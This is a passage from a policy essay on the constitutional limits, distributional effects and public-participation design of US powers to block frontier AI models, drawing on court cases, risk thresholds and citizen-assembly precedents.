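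Prior restraints also require special procedures. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must go to court to stop a film and prove that the law does not protect it. Any ban before the court rules must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. Anthropic's proposal comes close to meeting these requirements, because an agency would have to obtain a court's approval for an emergency block within a set time. The FRONTIER Act does not, because the developer, rather than the government, must go to court and usually cannot do so until the provisional stage is over.

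Export controls are even more vulnerable under Freedman. In Bernstein's case, the judges objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, faced no firm deadlines and were not subject to court review. Section 4821 protects an export order from most lawsuits, but if a judge decided that the order restricted speech, the lack of review would count against it.

### Pressure without an order

Officials can also violate the First Amendment without banning anything. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to be lenient about insurers' violations if they stopped doing business with it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that, if this was true, she had unconstitutionally used her power over the insurers to suppress the NRA's views. Judges consider the official's words and authority, and whether the recipient would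 reasonably perceive a threat.

Michael's statement that export controls can keep AI companies in line might count as such a threat. A developer would also have to show that officials used it to suppress speech, not just to get a dangerous weakness fixed. That would be easy to show if an official threatened to require a licence unless a chatbot stopped criticising the president. A request to delay GPT-5.6 because of its hacking capabilities is much harder to challenge on this ground, however strongly OpenAI felt the pressure.

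Customers would have even more difficulty. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court reversed a ruling that had restricted officials from pressing social media companies to remove posts. It held that the plaintiffs could not seek such an order because they had not shown that officials' requests, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause them further harm. Similarly, OpenAI might have restricted a powerful model for its own safety reasons. When a company agrees to an official's request, its users can therefore find it very hard to challenge that official in court.

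### Blocking a dangerous function

The government responds to the speech argument by saying it can restrict what a model does without restricting what anyone wants to say. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that broke the encryption on DVDs. The appeals court accepted that the program was speech but still upheld an order to remove it, because the order targeted the program's ability to unlock films and not any idea it expressed. Courts judge such a restriction less strictly than a ban on an opinion. In Thomas v. Chicago Park District (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Freedman safeguards do not apply to permit rules that don't depend on the content of speech, as long as the rules have clear standards and courts can review permit decisions.

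An order to stop a model from breaking into computers by itself would fit this reasoning well, because the attack works without anyone reading the code. An order to stop a model from giving instructions for growing a virus would fit less well, because the danger comes from what the model tells someone. The government might still win such a case. In Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful skills, such as how to petition the United Nations. The Court treated the ban as a restriction on speech but accepted the government's judgement that the teaching could help the groups commit violence.

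Taking a whole model offline because of one function is harder to defend. A model that can write exploits also translates letters and helps people draft complaints about the government. Even under the less strict test, a restriction must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A filter or verified access for the dangerous function, if effective, would therefore be easier to defend in court than a general shutdown. EFF accepts that serious cyber risks may justify limited rules but considers the June controls arbitrary.

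Officials who dislike a model's answers could also use a genuine danger as a pretext for blocking it. The Cato Institute warns that an administration could punish a company for a model it considers "too woke". Congress could reduce this risk by requiring officials to name in every order the dangerous function and the test that demonstrated it, and by forbidding them to consider the political or social views in a model's answers. Officials could still act against a cyber weapon, and a judge would have a clear rule to apply if they had discussed politics in their emails.

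## Whose harms count in a finding of catastrophic risk

When lawmakers define catastrophic risk, they also decide whose losses can justify a block. Judges can check whether officials followed the definition, but they can't add victims it leaves out. The American definitions count every death or serious injury equally. They count financial losses less equally, and they exclude damage that builds up in small amounts. The burdens of a block also fall unevenly, often on people who have no way to object.

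### Why a property threshold favours the wealthy

Under both California's S.B. 53 and the FRONTIER Act, an incident without mass casualties must cause more than $1 billion of property damage to count as catastrophic. That takes about 5,000 victims if each loses $200,000, or about 500,000 if each loses $2,000. Losing $2,000 may hurt someone who owns $20,000 as much as losing $200,000 hurts someone who owns $2 million, because each loses a tenth of what they own.

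The FRONTIER Act reduces this bias slightly by not counting falls in share value, because the rich own most shares. AGORA's copy of California's law has no such exception.

The thresholds are political choices. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of S.B. 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries and counted damage to "rights in money or property". The final law requires more than 50 and refers only to "property", which may make it harder to include lost wages or benefits. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but no official has to review whether the thresholds in the definition of catastrophic risk still protect the right people.

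Australia's "Robodebt" scheme caused harm that these definitions would miss, although it used simple automation and not a frontier model. From 2015 to 2019, the government unlawfully calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual incomes. It collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people, or roughly A$2,000 each. That total is below the American threshold. Even a much larger total would probably not have qualified, because the losses built up over years and the definitions do not list mistaken debt collection.

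Both American texts also exclude risks from the "lawful activity" of the federal government. If officials lawfully used a model to track migrants or cut benefits, any resulting harm would not count toward a finding of catastrophic risk, however many people it affected.

Congress shouldn't let the Secretary of Commerce take a model offline over unfair benefit decisions, because the agency responsible can stop using the model and courts can order repayment without affecting its other users. But Congress could easily reduce the bias in the property threshold by also covering any single incident in which a stated number of people lose their homes, most of their savings or essential services such as power and water, whatever their property is worth.

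### Victims in other countries

Neither American definition specifies where the victims must be, so on a literal reading 51 deaths in Lagos count as much as 51 in Chicago. A developer could object that American laws are normally presumed to apply only inside the United States. The Supreme Court held in Morrison v. National Australia Bank (2010) that a general mention of foreign commerce does not overcome that presumption, and the FRONTIER Act contains such a mention.

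The objection would probably fail when the developer is American, because the order would regulate what the company does at home. In WesternGeco v. ION (2018), the Supreme Court let an American patent owner recover profits lost abroad, because the infringement took place in the United States. Foreign victims still couldn't make the Secretary act, since under the bill the Secretary "may" issue an order but doesn't have to. The dollar threshold also protects poor countries badly, because a disaster could destroy almost as much as Samoa produces in a year without reaching $1 billion.

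The European Union's definition protects everyone in the Union, whatever their citizenship, but harm elsewhere counts only if the risk also has a significant impact on the Union market. A pandemic that began in Africa would meet that condition, while the manipulation of an African election might not. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's language models, and argues that such disruption would do much more damage in the global South.

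The table applies the definitions to four invented cases.

| Case | American definitions | European definition |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous cyberattack costs 6,000 people $200,000 each | Counts | Could count |
| The same attack costs 400,000 people $2,000 each | Does not count | Could count |
| An autonomous cyberattack on a power grid abroad kills 60 people | Probably counts | Only if it significantly affects the Union market |
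| Biased decisions cost a million people in the EU their benefits over five years | Does not count | Could count |

### The same disaster, unequal deaths

Even when a definition counts every death equally, officials can underestimate a danger if they imagine an average victim. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that disabled people in England were about 17% of the population but 60% of those who died with COVID-19 between January and November 2020. Age explains part of the difference, but among people of the same age, men whose disability limited them a lot were still 3.1 times as likely to die as men without a disability. The figure for women was 3.5. These ratios fell to 1.1 and 1.4 once the office also adjusted for housing, poverty, existing illness and similar factors, so much of the extra danger was linked to people's health and living conditions.

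Indigenous peoples have also suffered more than their neighbours in pandemics. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that, in 14 American states in the first half of 2020, American Indians and Alaska Natives died of COVID-19 at 1.8 times the age-adjusted rate of white people. Decisions by distant governments can affect how many people die. In November 1918, New Zealand's administrators let a ship carrying influenza land in Western Samoa, and about a fifth of the population died. The governor of neighbouring American Samoa kept ships away, and the territory recorded no deaths from the epidemic.

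A power failure kills people who depend on oxygen machines, dialysis or refrigerated insulin, and officials may miss many of these deaths at first. After Hurricane Maria cut off Puerto Rico's electricity in September 2017, the official death toll stood at 64 for months. Researchers at George Washington University later estimated that 2,975 more people than normal had died by the following February. The risk of death rose most, and stayed high longest, in the poorest municipalities. Officials who counted only direct deaths could therefore wrongly conclude that a cyberattack on a power grid would kill fewer than 50 people.

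Different AI-assisted attacks might harm different groups. The 1918 influenza killed many healthy young adults, for example, and theft from banks mostly hurts depositors. A finding of catastrophic risk should include an estimate of who would be hit hardest and count the deaths that follow when services fail.

### Who pays for a block

The June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted access by citizenship. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that such broad restrictions can "fracture teams" and slow repairs, because security companies rely on engineers who aren't American citizens. She said they may also push people towards less transparent workarounds (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026).

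The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict use by "categories of persons", with no rule against choosing them by nationality. Only the developer could request a hearing or apply to have the order lifted, so a Canadian engineer who lost access would have to rely on the developer to object. Congress should at least require evidence about the particular nationalities an order covers.

Among customers, security defenders complained most publicly in June. Earlier that month, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, and Gloster said that many companies with access were using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. She feared that the shutdown would leave them less time to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes the open letter asking officials to lift the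 order. The signatories said that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, but also that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding flaws. These claims partly undermine each other. If other models did the job nearly as well, the order protected the public less, but defenders also lost less. Neither Bracy nor Bloomberg Government says how many flaws went unrepaired because of the shutdown.

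Small firms have more reason than large ones to fear a block. Brian Hengesbaugh of the law firm Baker McKenzie advised companies to plan for AI models becoming unavailable, according to Bracy. A multinational can pay for contracts with several developers and keep its software compatible with all of them, while a firm of ten people may have built its only product on one model. Large companies are also more likely to know the officials who draw up lists of trusted partners. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, predicted that companies would spend their resources "competing for political favors" instead of customers.

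Blocking a model could harm people who rely on it because of a disability. In 2023, the app Be My Eyes began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe photographs to blind people. If officials suddenly blocked the model behind such an app, a blind user might be unable to read a letter or check a medicine label without help. Few people could have come to depend on Fable 5 in this way during its three days on the market, but a block on an established model would be much more serious. If this were safe enough, officials could reduce the harm by exempting such apps or by delaying the block until the apps had switched to another model.

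Countries without comparable models of their own can lose access to one when a foreign government blocks it, and they have no vote in that decision. The British MP Al Carns complained that researchers, companies and hospitals in Britain had been using Anthropic's model until "a foreign government" switched it off. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the order a wake-up call. These are politicians' reactions, and Bracy reports no measured harm to a hospital, but they show how a block can weaken later ones by giving other countries a reason to seek models the United States doesn't control. The European Commission had already proposed measures to build up the Union's own AI and cloud industries. Poorer countries are more likely to turn to published weights, including Chinese ones, which American officials can't switch off.

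### Do warnings of catastrophe displace present harms?

Some critics object to the focus on catastrophe itself. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace it to a group of ideologies that they call TESCREAL. The acronym covers transhumanism, which favours enhancing human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the distant future, along with five related movements. According to TIME, they argue that these ideologies lead followers to accept inequality and poverty if this makes a good long-term outcome for humanity slightly more likely. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces the paper in which Gebru and Torres connect the pursuit of human-level AI with eugenics.

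In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label explains much about a loosely connected set of beliefs. Even if the history is right, it concerns people's motives, and someone with objectionable reasons for worrying about a virus can still be right that a model would help to make one. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to a *Nature* editorial against talk of "AI doomsday", argues that a sufficiently terrible danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

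The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. All participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely it was or how much it would matter.

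Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 points in the third. In the second study, participants who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses (p = 0.051). In the larger third study, their rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely in that study, but a small one is possible.

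People in the third study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to mobilise the public, similarly reports from a message test with 1,063 respondents that concern rises when messages describe harms close to people's lives, such as job losses. This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about more than one kind of harm at once.

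But Gebru and Torres's complaint is largely about powerful institutions, and Hoes and Gilardi measured individuals' opinions after a single exposure. A survey participant can worry about two dangers at once, but Congress can't devote the same dollar or hearing to both. The experiments also can't show how months of such coverage would affect people's priorities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as unresolved. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

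Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, rejects the sharp division between the two kinds of harm. In her decisive scenario, a single superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. In the accumulative one, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her example begins with years of manipulation, surveillance, job losses and declining trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, and governments can't restore order because people no longer believe them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) made a related argument that today's harms can worsen other existential risks.

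An official applying the American definitions could count the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario but not the years of damage that made it so destructive. One objection to the scenario is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the global disruption from COVID-19. That reply is only partly convincing, because the world recovered from the pandemic, and its connections also helped vaccines spread. Another objection is that such a complicated process is impossible to track, but she answers that its complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. She describes a possible route to catastrophe and calls for simulations to test the idea, but she doesn't estimate its probability.

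Her proposals suggest that a power to block models mainly suits decisive risks. She wants centralised control of the most advanced systems, but for accumulating harms she recommends a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators do. If hundreds of AI products each contribute a little to the decline of trust, removing one of them achieves almost nothing. A narrow definition is therefore defensible in a law on emergency blocks, provided other laws cover the harms it leaves out.

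Congress could weaken some of those other laws while legislating on catastrophe. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the package from which the FRONTIER Act came would also override, for three years, state laws on how AI models are built. Trahan's office said this would affect a California law requiring summaries of training data and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. State rules on how people use AI would survive, as would general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Obernolte said at the time that Congress could combine the pieces into one bill. If it did, a law against catastrophes would also remove some protections against present harms, though the industry's wish for a single national standard would be at least as much a cause as fear of catastrophe.

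## How affected and marginalised groups can take part

The people who would suffer most from a dangerous model, or from a sudden block on one, rarely take part in the decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer can ask for a hearing. Anthropic wants an agency to consult civil society each year about which developers the rules should cover, but its options for blocking a model include roles only for the agency, evaluators, developers and courts.

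How much outsiders can contribute depends on the stage of the decision. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that ordinary citizens are well placed to say beforehand which risks a society should accept, and to judge afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. Diagnosing a technical incident, however, requires specialists, speed and sometimes access to dangerous information. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that the public had helped to set.

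### Judging risk without being an expert

Security testers are far better than a random group of citizens at measuring how often a model writes working attack code. But no test shows whether a 1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable, or whether blind people should lose a reading aid to make a power failure less likely. Experts have opinions on these questions, but their training gives them no special authority to answer them, and the people who would bear the loss have a stronger claim to a say.

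The two kinds of question overlap. For example, officials who choose how many false alarms a test may produce are making a value judgement inside a technical procedure. Affected people also know facts that experts miss. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes planners in Denver who assumed that poor residents needed shopping lessons because local stores overcharged them. The residents explained that those stores also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to create credit institutions.

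NASA sought public judgement on a rare and catastrophic danger in November 2014, when it held day-long citizen discussions about asteroids in Phoenix and Boston. *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues, 2015) reports that 98 people took part in Phoenix and 88 in Boston. The organisers chose participants to reflect each state's population and limited the number of space enthusiasts. Participants sat at tables of six to eight with a trained facilitator, and NASA's experts answered technical questions. Each person received $100, which helped people on low incomes to attend.

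One session presented imaginary asteroids of different sizes, some with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth and some with a 50% chance. Across all the scenarios, participants most often chose to deflect the asteroid with a nuclear explosion, but many were reluctant to do so unless an impact that could devastate a continent was very likely. Their reluctance resembles Alexy's rule that a more serious interference requires more certain facts, and they reached this position without doing any orbital calculations. Other participants refused the nuclear option even for an asteroid that would destroy the planet.

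The forums also showed how the setting can influence people's answers. David Gamez, who took part in Phoenix, told Issues in Science and Technology's *How Would You Defend the Planet From Asteroids?* that he worried about nuclear fallout until the others at his table persuaded him otherwise. He may have heard better arguments or just grown tired of being the only one who disagreed. Organisers should therefore also record each person's view privately, before and after the discussion.

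### Telling influence from consultation

Arnstein had advised the American government on citizen participation in its urban programmes, and had seen officials call almost anything "participation". She ranked eight forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the result. The lowest two are manipulation and "therapy", in which officials try to win people over or correct their attitudes. She called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism because officials keep the right to decide. Citizens have real power only in the top three forms, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

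The table applies her definitions to methods that could be used for AI. She did not rate most of these herself.

| Method | Where it fits best | What officials must do | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public comment | Rules on thresholds and tests | Answer significant comments | Consultation |
| Seats on an advisory body | Threat scenarios | Usually nothing | Placation |
| Citizens' assembly chosen by lot | Acceptable risk; later inquiry | Whatever they promised beforehand | Consultation or higher |
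| Funded public advocate | Review before release; hearings | Answer the advocate's case | Placation; partnership if the advocate can negotiate terms |
| Right to petition | Emergency order and renewal | Decide by a deadline, with reasons | Consultation |
| Indigenous consent | Measures that affect a particular people | Stop if the people refuse | Partnership or higher |

A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder isn't always better. If citizens had full control over an emergency order, a few hundred people would have to decide within hours whether a classified test was sound. Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and noted that powerless people are not a single bloc. Even a panel with a lot of power could therefore leave out some affected groups, such as people who depend on oxygen machines.

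### Setting thresholds

When an American agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft, invite comments and respond to the significant ones. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignores a serious objection, so commenting gives people more influence than most forms of consultation. A disability organisation could argue, for example, that a finding of catastrophic risk should count deaths from power failures. Agencies do not have to invite comments on export-control orders like the one against Fable 5, because Congress exempted such orders from the law that requires it.

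Khan points out that OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation leaves out public comment, although it expects the regulator to keep revising its standards. Without it, the companies that understand the technology best could steer each revision in private.

Organised interests can also abuse an open process. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net-neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including about 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. Officials should therefore judge comments by their evidence and arguments rather than count them as votes.

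The AI Act gives outsiders seats on an advisory forum, which includes industry, small firms, academia and civil society. The forum is separate from the scientific panel that can issue alerts. The Commission appoints its members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum must meet at least twice a year and prepares opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. The Act does not require either body to answer these opinions, so the forum ranks as placation on Arnstein's ladder, regardless of the quality of its advice.

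A citizens' assembly chooses its members by lot instead of relying on organisations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one that met for four days in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. In response, 734 people answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing and available to attend, and 40 took part. They produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans.

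Only about 2.5% of those invited had volunteered, which matters for marginalised groups because the organisers could not draw anyone who had ignored the letter. People with a degree from a university or university of applied sciences made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49% of the volunteers. The organisers used a weighted draw to bring their share down to 37.5%, but very few of the participants were unemployed. An assembly on catastrophic risk would have to recruit some members through clinics, shelters and community groups as well as by post.

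An assembly would also need a promise from officials. A university ran the Swiss assembly, and its members could only hope that politicians would take up their proposals. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports a recommendation that the British government set up a permanent assembly on AI. That recommendation came from 99 people at a one-day event for government, the health service, finance and other sectors, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Informatics researchers contribute to report on shaping the future of AI*. Most were organised stakeholders who already have ways of reaching ministers.

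A public debate open to anyone can over-represent people with strong views, because they have more reason to take part. The British government sponsored one such debate, GM Nation, in 2003, before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops commercially. Over six weeks, people held more than 600 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires, and 54% of respondents never wanted the crops grown in Britain. Poortinga and Pidgeon's *Public Perceptions of Genetically Modified Food and Crops, and the GM Nation? Public Debate* (2004) reports a survey of a representative sample shortly afterwards, in which 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and many were undecided.

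The organisers had anticipated this problem, so they also convened 77 people who had not been involved in the issue. These participants became more worried as they learned more, so the opposition did not come only from campaigners. In March 2004, ministers rejected a general ban and approved one type of maize subject to conditions. They relied mainly on field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife. The manufacturer abandoned the maize within weeks because it considered the conditions too burdensome. The debate may have made ministers more cautious, but nobody can show that it did because they had never said what result would change their minds.

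### Choosing threat scenarios

The people an attack would hurt can suggest dangers that evaluators have not thought of. A nurse at a dialysis centre may know that it can run for only a day without clean water, and she can explain this without knowing how to break into a water company. Participants can therefore discuss consequences, such as a week without power, while only cleared specialists handle the details of how an attack would work. This avoids most of the risk that a public discussion will teach someone how to carry one out.

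Large surveys are less useful for this purpose. In the Swiss questionnaire, 81% of respondents were very worried about hacking and other malicious uses of AI, and 50% about biased or unfair decisions. Officials who followed that ranking would test for hacking first, which is sensible for emergency blocks. But they can learn little from an average about the few people whose benefits depend on an automated decision.

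The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that wants more public input into AI, runs Global Dialogues, the largest international exercise of this kind. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that more than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part over seven rounds. Participants answer questions about a topic and give their reasons through an AI-based interface. In the 2025 results, 55% trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted the companies that build them. This gap in trust is a modest argument against letting developers choose the scenarios.

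The Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP's) figures need careful interpretation. Its *Democracy and AI* reports six dialogues with over 10,000 participants for the same year, and says that 58% thought AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives. The other report gives 37% for a similar question about government representatives, and uses 58% for people who trust chatbots more than elected representatives. Different rounds or wording might explain the differences. In one round, CIP also surveyed only 1,000 people from around 70 countries, or about 14 per country on average, which is too few to represent a minority within any of them.

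CIP says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used its findings to test assumptions and plan evaluations. It also claims that evaluations built with its tools influenced release decisions, which would mean the public has already had some influence on them. But CIP names no model whose release changed as a result, and it has an interest in making its work look effective.

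### Review before release

The best precedent for public review before a dangerous technology goes ahead is Canada's inquiry into burying nuclear waste. Atomic Energy of Canada, a state company, wanted to bury spent fuel deep in the rock of the Canadian Shield. The government appointed a panel, chaired by the retired diplomat Blair Seaborn, to review whether the plan was safe and acceptable to the public. The panel heard more than 500 speakers at hearings in five provinces in 1996 and 1997, and received about as many written submissions.

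In 1998 the panel concluded that the company had, on balance, shown the plan to be technically safe enough for that stage, but had not shown it to be safe from a social perspective. The plan lacked broad public support, so the panel advised against adopting it in that form. The panel also wanted a new agency, independent of the nuclear industry, and a separate process designed with Indigenous peoples.

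As the panel had also advised, the government did not start looking for a site. But a 2002 law let the companies that produced the waste set up the new organisation, which the panel had wanted to be independent of them. The hearings therefore delayed the project and changed how Canada went about it, but they left the industry in control.

Seaborn's panel took more than eight years, while a frontier model may be out of date in one. Officials can't hold nationwide hearings for each release. They could, however, assess technical safety and public acceptability separately, as the panel did. About every two years, an assembly would decide what level of risk is acceptable and which groups need extra protection. Evaluators would then check each model against those decisions.

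For an individual model, a funded public advocate would be quicker. Many American states pay an official to represent households when a power company asks to raise its prices. An AI advocate could have engineers on staff, access to the developer's risk report and the right to question evaluators. A tenants' group or a small clinic could not get any of this on its own. The advocate would still have to choose between groups whose interests conflict, since hospitals may want a model blocked and blind users may want it kept. One solution is to also reimburse groups that take part separately, as California does in utility cases when a group contributes substantially to the decision.

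Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fair. They want organisations to recognise participation as work. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues also warn that powerful institutions can co-opt participation. A developer could invite a disability group to test a model, thank it in the release notes and ignore what it found. Paying the group would not prevent this, but the findings would be harder to ignore if the group could publish them and the developer had to answer them before release.

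### When a people can refuse

Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to take part than other affected groups, because they govern themselves. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), states should consult them to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. The declaration isn't a binding treaty. When the United States endorsed it in 2010, it said it understood the consent provision to require meaningful consultation, but not necessarily agreement. On Arnstein's ladder, this reading lowers the requirement from a form of shared power to consultation.

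In Canada's search for a nuclear waste site, the industry's organisation eventually promised to build only where it found willing hosts. It chose a site in Ontario in November 2024, after the town of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had both agreed to proceed. Wabigoon Lake said it had agreed to further study and had not approved the project. Neighbouring Eagle Lake First Nation went to court because it considered the site part of its territory too.

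This procedure would be hard to apply to a national model release. The United States recognises more than 570 tribes. If each had a veto, one refusal could keep the model from everyone else. If a majority decided, the tribes that voted no would not have consented. Letting a tribe veto a block would be worse, since it could leave a dangerous model online.

Consent makes more sense when officials or companies want something from a particular people. A tribe should be able to refuse to let a developer test a model in its clinics or train one on recordings of its language. Birhane and colleagues describe how Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, kept control of the speech recordings it had collected to build language tools. Any consent should cover one stage at a time, as the Wabigoon Lake decision did. For a nationwide block, officials should instead consult tribal governments directly and exempt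 essential tribal services where that is safe.

### Petitions during an emergency

After officials issue an emergency order, people need a way to tell them about effects the officials overlooked. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, but the Supreme Court held in Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight (1984) that officials need not listen or respond. A useful right to petition therefore has to come from a statute.

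The emergency suspension of phenformin followed a consumer group's petition. A group of rural hospitals could similarly ask for an order against a model that criminals were using to attack them.

People other than the developer should be able to petition against an order. Congress could entitle them, like the developer, to an answer within 14 days if they show that the order threatens their health, safety or livelihood. Rival developers would be tempted to pay for petitions against each other, so petitioners should have to disclose who funds them and submit evidence under oath. Officials could answer identical petitions together.

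### A standing panel in a 45-day order

Petitioners can describe their own losses, but they can't weigh them against other people's. A standing panel could weigh the losses of different groups if its members were ready before an emergency. Suppose Congress creates a panel of 15 people who serve two-year terms. Nine come from a weighted lottery, and groups at high risk, including disabled people and Indigenous nations, nominate the other six. Nobody who works for a developer or receives money from one may join. The panel has its own lawyer and two technical experts.

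Five members and one of the experts hold security clearances, which they need in advance because the checks can take months. Requiring clearances for all 15 would exclude many of the people the panel is meant to include, because non-citizens generally can't get one, and close relatives abroad or debts can count against an applicant.

In this invented case, testers find that a hosted model can break into hospital networks by itself. The developer requests a hearing on day 10.

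| Day | Panel | Secretary of Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Staff alert the members | Suspends the whole model at once |
| 1 | Cleared members read the evidence; the others read a summary | Provides both |
| 3 | Lists groups that have lost essential services | Sends the list to Congress with the order |
| 6 | Asks to exempt an app for blind people and a translation service for clinics | Has three days to answer |
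| 9 | Receives written reasons | Exempts the app; refuses the translation service because its connection also gives access to the coding tools |
| 20 | Reports that the developer has built a connection for translation only | Exempts it after a test |
| 30 | Votes 11 to 4 to keep the coding tools blocked while rural hospitals repair their systems | Receives the advice and the dissent |
| 40 | Sends a short comment on the hearing | Decides the developer's case |
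| 45 | Publishes its advice | Issues a final order that answers the advice |

The panel doesn't slow down the emergency response, because the order takes effect before anyone consults the panel. It advises on exemptions, unequal burdens and whether the remaining danger justifies a longer block, but it doesn't vote on whether the testers were right.

Secrecy remains a problem because the five cleared members can't tell the other ten what they have read, much as Britain's special advocates can't speak freely to the people they represent. The Secretary should therefore have to give all the members an unclassified summary, and the cleared members should say publicly whether they consider it fair. If they say it is unfair, Congress and the courts would have a reason to look at the secret evidence.

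If each member works ten days during the order at $500 a day, the panel costs $75,000 plus staff. A block that costs the public $50 million a week costs them that much in about 15 minutes. Federal jurors receive only $50 a day, which is manageable for someone whose employer keeps paying their salary but not for a cleaner paid by the hour. Members would also need money for child care, interpreters and personal assistants.

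A duty to answer advice already exists elsewhere in American government. The Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* proposes similar "docking points" for the United Nations' July 2026 talks on AI, where officials would have to hear and consider the results of public deliberations.

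Congress should make the Secretary's answer to the panel part of the final order, so that a court can check whether it addresses the panel's main points. If it doesn't, the court could send the order back for better reasons while keeping the model blocked.

Even so, Arnstein would call this placation, because the Secretary can reject everything the panel says. This power is acceptable for the first 45 days but less so when the final order expires on day 135, because the panel has had months to study the case by then. Congress could require the Secretary to either get the panel's agreement to a renewal or persuade a court that the block is still necessary. The panel would then share power over long blocks, and a mistaken vote could not by itself release the model.

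### Checking whether anyone listened

A later inquiry should examine whether officials acted within the limits they had accepted, who was hurt and whether participation made a difference. New members drawn by lot should take part, because the standing panel would otherwise be judging its own advice. They also need someone with the power to demand documents. Australia's royal commission on the Robodebt scheme could question former ministers as well as hear from people who had received false debt notices, but a citizens' assembly could not have compelled documents or testimony.

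It is hard to tell whether participation changed a decision. When NASA had to choose between capturing a small asteroid and collecting a boulder from a larger one, the organisers of public forums on the choice moved them earlier so that the results would arrive in time. ASU News' *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative* (2015) reports that managers received the results before they decided. NASA picked the option that participants had favoured by a wide margin. But with only two options, a random choice would have matched the public's preference half the time, and NASA also had engineering reasons for its choice.

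Participants also had little say over whether the mission was a good idea. NASA's team wanted to discuss how to capture an asteroid rather than why, partly because the mission was already controversial. Taming Complexity's *Why NASA's Asteroid Redirect Mission Failed* calls the forums well run but "tacked on to an existing process". The government cancelled the mission in 2017. An AI panel would have the same weakness if officials let it discuss exemptions but not whether the block should continue.

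Officials could show how the public's advice affected their decision by writing down a provisional decision before they see the advice. Afterwards they would publish the provisional and final decisions and classify each recommendation as already planned, adopted because of the advice, rejected with reasons, or ignored. An independent reviewer should check six months later whether officials had carried out the recommendations they adopted. Interviews with participants would help to find recommendations that officials had softened in the summary.

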